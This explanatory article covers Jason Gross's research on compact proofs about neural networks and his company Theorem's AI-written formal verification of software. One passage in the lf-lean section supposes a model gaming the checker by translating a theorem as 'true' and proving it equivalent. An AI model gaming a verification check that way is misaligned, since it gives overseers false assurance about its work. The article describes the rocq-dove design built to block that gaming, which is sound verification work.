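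Earlier researchers had found that such models place numbers around a circle and turn addition into a combination of angles. In the type that Yip and colleagues studied, the model averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives half the angle it needs, and the MLP then doubles it. Nobody had explained how. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own angle φ on the input side and almost exactly 2φ on the output side, and that these angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates the area under a curve, with one rectangle per neuron:

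```
∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c))
```

The integral runs once around the circle. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The inputs are a and b, c is a possible answer, and k sets how quickly the numbers wind around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

This explanation let the team bound the error of the approximation in time proportional to the number of neurons, without trying every input. For the four values of k in their main model, they proved upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error, where any bound below 1 is informative. The actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds are loose because the team could not explain why overestimates in some rectangles cancel underestimates in others so well. The bounds also cover only the MLP's calculation, not the accuracy of the whole model. Gross says that whenever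 he got stuck shortening a proof, he found he had not understood that part of the network.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found the same thing in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, a project that Gross advised. Their networks take two ways of rearranging five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had given different explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues found additional structure that linked the two explanations, and used it to build an idealised version of each network. The idealised version is so symmetric that checking one input is enough to check them all. If it scores the right answer above the others by more than the real network can differ from it, the real network must also be right.

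The method took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force, and the advantage should grow for larger groups of rearrangements. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but for about half it proved nothing. Wu and colleagues examined those failures and found that many of the networks did not fit their explanation.

One of the earlier explanations gave a vacuous bound for every network. It had survived tests in which researchers altered parts of a network and watched the effect, but Wu and colleagues got similar test results from a network that could not have worked as the explanation described. They caution that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may have been too pessimistic. A tight bound is strong evidence in favour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly treats compact proofs as a way to assess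 the accuracy and simplicity of explanations from other methods.

Gross says the tedious techniques for bounding the difference between a real network and an idealised one carried over unchanged from Max-of-K to both projects. The symmetry that Yip found in modular addition also inspired the work on rearrangements. However, all three tasks are tiny and, unlike language, have exact mathematical descriptions.

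### Crosscoders and larger models

People had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. In 2025, Gross advised a project on automating this with crosscoders. A crosscoder describes the activity in many layers of a network at once as a sum of a few features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts.

The proposed proof takes the crosscoder's description of each piece of data, calculates how well the model would perform if that description were exact, and then bounds the error layer by layer. If features did not interact, a program could follow each feature through the network separately instead of each piece of data, and there are usually far fewer features than pieces of data. Because features do interact, the program compares the strongest feature at each neuron with every other feature present. Early in the project, Gross told Filan that he expected the bounds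 to be vacuous and that he had not yet worked out whether the method would take less computation than brute force.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, confirms the first expectation. The method can produce a proof in principle, but the errors of current crosscoders make the bound for a whole model vacuous. The bound is informative only within a single MLP layer. The team therefore treats the error term as the main result, since it measures how strongly features interact.

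They tested this measure on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes short stories. Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy. In the second layer, with a moderate penalty, the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. A much stronger penalty halved what the full crosscoder recovered. The crosscoder also recovered less of the model's performance in later layers, as little as 13%, compared with over 90% in the first.

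Gross had already told Filan not to expect compact proofs about large models in the form companies deploy them, beyond small savings such as treating two capitalisations of a word as one case. He thought such proofs might be possible for high-stakes uses if developers were willing to retrain their models to make them easier to explain.

Filan also asked what people should prove. A guarantee of good average performance on training data does little to rule out a rare catastrophe. Gross suggested proving a rough stand-in for safety over a much wider range of inputs, for example that a second model would judge every output harmless. The second model could be wrong, but a short enough proof might show people why the outputs look harmless, and so help them tell whether they are. This would require a very short proof about a very large model. Filan said the discussion was making him more pessimistic,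 and Gross said this was warranted. Gross already thought that, for guarantees about behaviour, it made more sense to prove things about the programs that AI systems write than about the systems themselves.

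## Theorem and AI-written proofs about software

Gross's case for Theorem starts with the problem that AI models already write code faster than people can review it. He told VentureBeat that if someone asked him to review 60,000 lines, he wouldn't know how. With a proof, reviewers would have to check only the specification. But Fiat Cryptography took fifteen person-years, so proofs can replace review only if they take much less human work, and Gross thinks that means AI has to write them.

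He makes a similar argument about security. AI is making it cheaper to find and exploit bugs, so defenders who fix bugs one at a time will have to work harder with each generation of models. A proof that rules out a whole class of bugs stays valid however capable attackers become. When VentureBeat asked whether regulators should require verification for AI-written code in critical systems, Gross replied that verification had become so cheap that failing to use it there might count as gross negligence.

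### Proofs about programs instead of models

In the podcast interview, Filan asked Gross about guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that aims to prove that AI systems act safely. Filan was unsure whether its proponents want proofs about an AI system itself or about what it produces, such as code. Gross preferred proofs about what the AI produces. He said that people who need guarantees about a critical system probably shouldn't put a general language model in the middle of it. They could instead have the model write a smaller program for the job, which would be cheaper to run and easier to prove correct.

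Filan objected that many important systems still rely on people, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, because nobody has written a program that does the work as well as they do. He suggested that these jobs may need something as messy as a language model. Gross accepted that this was plausible. In that case, he said, developers should simplify the model and work out how it does the task, then have an AI build a new, easier-to-verify version on the same principles.

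He was more confident about ordinary software because proofs about it tend to be long and tedious rather than deep. A typical proof checks case after case to show that a program never reads past the end of an array. Often the most interesting step is stating a property that holds on every pass through a loop. By early 2025, Gross had found that the best models could basically write such proofs when he gave them similar examples and the proof assistant's error messages.

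Gross saw the remaining obstacles as engineering problems. Models had been trained on much less proof-assistant code than Python. Small mistakes also matter more in proofs, because a minor error invalidates a proof, while a program with one may still mostly work. Proofs are also long. At 10 to 100 lines of proof per line of code, the 30 million lines of Linux would need between 300 million and 3 billion lines of proof. Gross thought money could solve the problem of volume, because buying more computation is easier than finding more PhD-level engineers. The last obstacle was the slowness of proof assistants, the subject of his thesis. He estimated that between zero and two performance engineers had worked on Coq in about 40 years, so he expected many easy gains.

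### The company

Gross announced the start-up in the same interview, before he and Agrawal had decided whether to run it for profit. One early idea was a tool to prove that refactoring (reorganising code) leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. Another was to translate proofs between Coq and Lean. More ambitiously, he wondered whether a model could take a verified C compiler and the source code of the Rust compiler and produce a verified Rust compiler. He expected that at some level of difficulty between these tasks, models would fail to turn good informal reasoning into formal proofs, and the company would work on that problem.

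Theorem went through Y Combinator's Spring 2025 batch and then raised $6 million in seed funding. Khosla Ventures led the round, which also included Y Combinator, e14, SAIF and Halcyon. Gross contributes expertise in programming languages and verification, while Agrawal, a machine-learning engineer who also worked on compact proofs, focuses on training the models. The company had four employees when it announced the funding. On its website, Theorem says it aims for AI that is as good at verifying programs as it is at writing Python.

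VentureBeat reports that Theorem's customers work in AI research, chip design tools and computing on graphics processors. One customer had a 1,500-page specification and an old parser that crashed, leaked memory and handled only 10 megabits per second. Theorem's system wrote a 16,000-line replacement that runs at 1 gigabit per second, and the customer deployed it without reading the code. The customer relied on an executable specification of a few hundred lines and a tool for checking that the new parser matched the intended behaviour. Gross wants this kind of reduction in how much people have to read, but it depends on those few hundred lines capturing what matters in the 1,500 pages.

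Competition has grown quickly. &Truth, founded in early 2026, raised a seed round more than eleven times the size of Theorem's (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). It plans to build on Lean to check code in many programming languages and produce proofs that outsiders can inspect.

### Looking for rare bugs with less computation

Theorem's first published technique, from October 2025, produces tests instead of complete proofs. *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* calls the technique fractional proof decomposition and describes it as a combination of two older methods. The first is property-based testing, in which a programmer states a property that should always hold and a tool tries many generated inputs to look for a violation. The second is partial evaluation, which Fiat Cryptography used to simplify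 its general algorithms. Combining them lets a tool use the program's structure to decide what to test.

The number of tries random testing needs is proportional to a bug's rarity, so a bug that affects one input in a million takes about a million tries to find. Theorem says the work its technique requires grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose a program fails only when 20 true-or-false settings take one particular combination of values. There are about a million combinations. If the program's structure lets a tool examine one setting at a time, the tool needs around 20 checks, and doubling the number of combinations adds only one more. The reduction is smaller when a program is harder to divide into parts that can be checked separately.

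Theorem demonstrated the technique on a bug at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. In top-K sampling, the program keeps only the K most probable candidates and picks from those. The specification says that no discarded candidate should be more probable than one that is kept. Anthropic's bug was in an approximate version of this operation. Theorem generated its tests from the high-level specification, without using the code that Anthropic had written to reproduce the bug.

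VentureBeat wrote that the technique had identified the bug, but Theorem itself claims that its tests would have caught it. This is weaker evidence than finding an unknown bug, because the company knew where the bug was when it chose the example.

### Translating a textbook from Rocq to Lean

Theorem's next project, *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, dealt with full proofs. People normally write a new specification for each program, so the work of writing and reviewing specifications grows with the number of programs. For some tasks, however, "correct" always means the same thing. A translated, refactored or optimised program should do what the original did. For such tasks, *lf-lean* proposes writing one generator that produces the specification for every instance, so people have to review only the generator.

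Gross led the project and developed the generator, called rocq-dove, for translations from Rocq to Lean. The team applied it to *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on functional programming and program proofs that contains 1,276 formal statements. Each translation went through five steps:

1. rocq-dove reads the Rocq source and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. An AI model translates the source into Lean.
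3. An existing tool converts the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in one language and Rocq can compare them. No such tool exists for the opposite direction.
4. The model writes a Rocq proof that the original and the re-imported version are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the required theorem and adds no unsupported assumptions. If it fails, the model tries again.

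rocq-dove cannot define "equivalent" as strictly equal, because Rocq treats two separately written definitions of the same data type as different. For data types, it instead requires an isomorphism, a pair of functions that convert between the two types without losing information. This requirement is too weak for theorems, because any two true statements meet it. A model could translate "my compiler is correct" as "true" and prove the two equivalent. rocq-dove therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond, down to the functions and types they are built from.

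Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, some on as many as 61. Models did badly when they had to translate a statement along with all its dependencies, and never succeeded with more than nine dependencies at once. The team solved this by giving the models dependencies that were already translated and verified, so that each task covered only the new material.

The models then completed 1,237 of the 1,276 statements, or 97%, without help. Of the other 39, six were very difficult and blocked the remaining 33. A team member solved those six by hand in about 15 hours, and the models finished the rest. Length was the best predictor of difficulty, which rose sharply once a statement added 17 or more lines of new code.

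Theorem translated the book's theorems but not their proofs. The roughly 215,000 lines of Rocq proof in the final result show that the Lean statements match the originals, but don't provide new evidence that those statements are true. Leaving out the proofs is almost always safe, because later material in the book depends on what a theorem states, not on how someone proved it. The unproved Lean statements can also be used to test other AI systems.

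The company's headline figure is a 350-fold speed-up. It estimates that people would have needed 2.5 person-years to prove the translations correct, or about 5,200 working hours, roughly 350 times 15 hours. The estimate is based on a survey of large verification projects, where the median was 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. An appendix applies this rate to the 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 person-years, not 2.5. The estimate fits the textbook's 6,000 lines of source, which would take about 2.3 person-years. Source lines are the appropriate comparison because the survey counted lines of code verified, not lines of proof.

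Even so, the figure is rough. The 15 hours cover only the six hard statements and leave out the work of building rocq-dove and the software that ran the models. The surveyed projects include an operating-system kernel and a compiler, which are quite unlike textbook exercises. Theorem also used the result to argue that AI's performance on verified programming is catching up with its performance on unverified code, but the trend line is based on four benchmarks whose difficulty the company estimated from its own trials with people.

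### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Existing software in languages such as C is harder to verify because it comes without a specification and was not written to be verified. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which Gross and Agrawal co-wrote, reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from the libraries' existing tests.

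A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. To set one up, a programmer writes a small entry point that takes any string of bytes and passes it to part of the code being tested, such as a function that opens an image. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these tests continuously on widely used open-source software and has found thousands of bugs. Like any testing, though, fuzzing can miss rare bugs.

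A fuzz-test entry point is nearly a specification, because its author expects no input to make it crash. Anthropic and Theorem stated that expectation as a theorem: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check written into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved this for 239 entry points in a few weeks. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. As with lf-lean, one general definition of correctness covered many programs.

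Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines. OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describes a proof of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That ratio, about 33 lines per instruction, would be impractical for human authors. In 2025, Gross had estimated that Linux might need 300 million lines at the low end, and the 180 million lines are 60% of that.

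The proofs concern compiled programs, the instructions a processor runs, rather than their source code. This removes the need to trust the compiler, which had caused wrong answers in Fiat Cryptography's P-256 code. Nobody has to rewrite an old library in a language designed for verification, either. The instructions were for RISC-V, a processor design that is easier to model mathematically than the x86 design in most PCs and servers. But compiling the same library for x86 gives a different program, which the RISC-V proof does not cover.

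Others have begun to close that gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two firms believe is the first published machine-checked proof about a complete x86 Linux program of this kind, including the standard C library. The firms also combined AI models with expert guidance, and chose x86 because many real systems use it.

Trying to prove that a program never crashes is also a good way to find crashes. For example, where the program might read past the end of an array, Claude has to prove that the position is always in range, which is impossible if some input puts it out of range. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. Finding unknown bugs in heavily tested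 software is stronger evidence for the approach than the top-K demonstration was.

The guarantees hold only for a model of Linux on RISC-V with a fixed amount of memory, where each program runs as a single thread and includes all of its library code. They do not cover faulty hardware, bugs that arise when several threads interact, libraries that a program loads while running, or parts of a library that the chosen entry points never reach. Claude failed to prove some targets, so 239 is a count of successes and not a success rate. Anthropic published the specifications for those targets and the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, and invited outsiders to check the work.

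### What a proof leaves out

A library can meet the no-crash specification and still be useless. For example, an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would pass. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They agree that AI-written formal models are very effective at finding bugs, but say that finding bugs does not yet establish whether the code is correct. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but gains little confidence in a system from hearing that it is "formally verified", partly because people use the phrase to mean so many different things.

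A test of lean-zip illustrates the problem. Ten AI agents had written this compression program in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file under a gigabyte always returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, reports that its author removed the proofs and documentation and told Claude to attack the code. In over 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude found no memory bugs in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

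The first was in the unverified code that reads ZIP archives. That code used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The theorem about decompression could not have ruled this out, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send any data.

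The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. When n is the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program tries to read an enormous file into a 23-byte space. Every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works, so proving more about lean-zip's own code would not have found this bug.

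Working on compiled programs, as Theorem did with Anthropic, partly solves the second problem. A compiled program includes the library code it needs, so the proof covers a faulty memory calculation in that code if an entry point can trigger it. The first problem remains wherever nobody has written an entry point.

Specifications are difficult to write, so Theorem reuses existing ones. In lf-lean, the original program served as the specification for its translation, and in the work with Anthropic, existing tests served as the specification. This saves a great deal of work, but a faithful translation also preserves the original's mistakes.

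Gross also argues that a proof of a modest property can rule out much more than it seems to. His example to Filan was a browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". An attacker who could run any code on the browser could make it print, so a proof of this property would also show that no such attack is possible. A guarantee that the browser very rarely prints without a click would not show this, since an attacker needs only one way in. The no-crash theorems are valuable for security in the same way, because they exclude the memory errors with which many attacks begin, but they don't rule out a program that computes the wrong answer without such an error.

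That requires someone to specify the right answer, and the Anthropic project included two attempts to do this. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the real CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.
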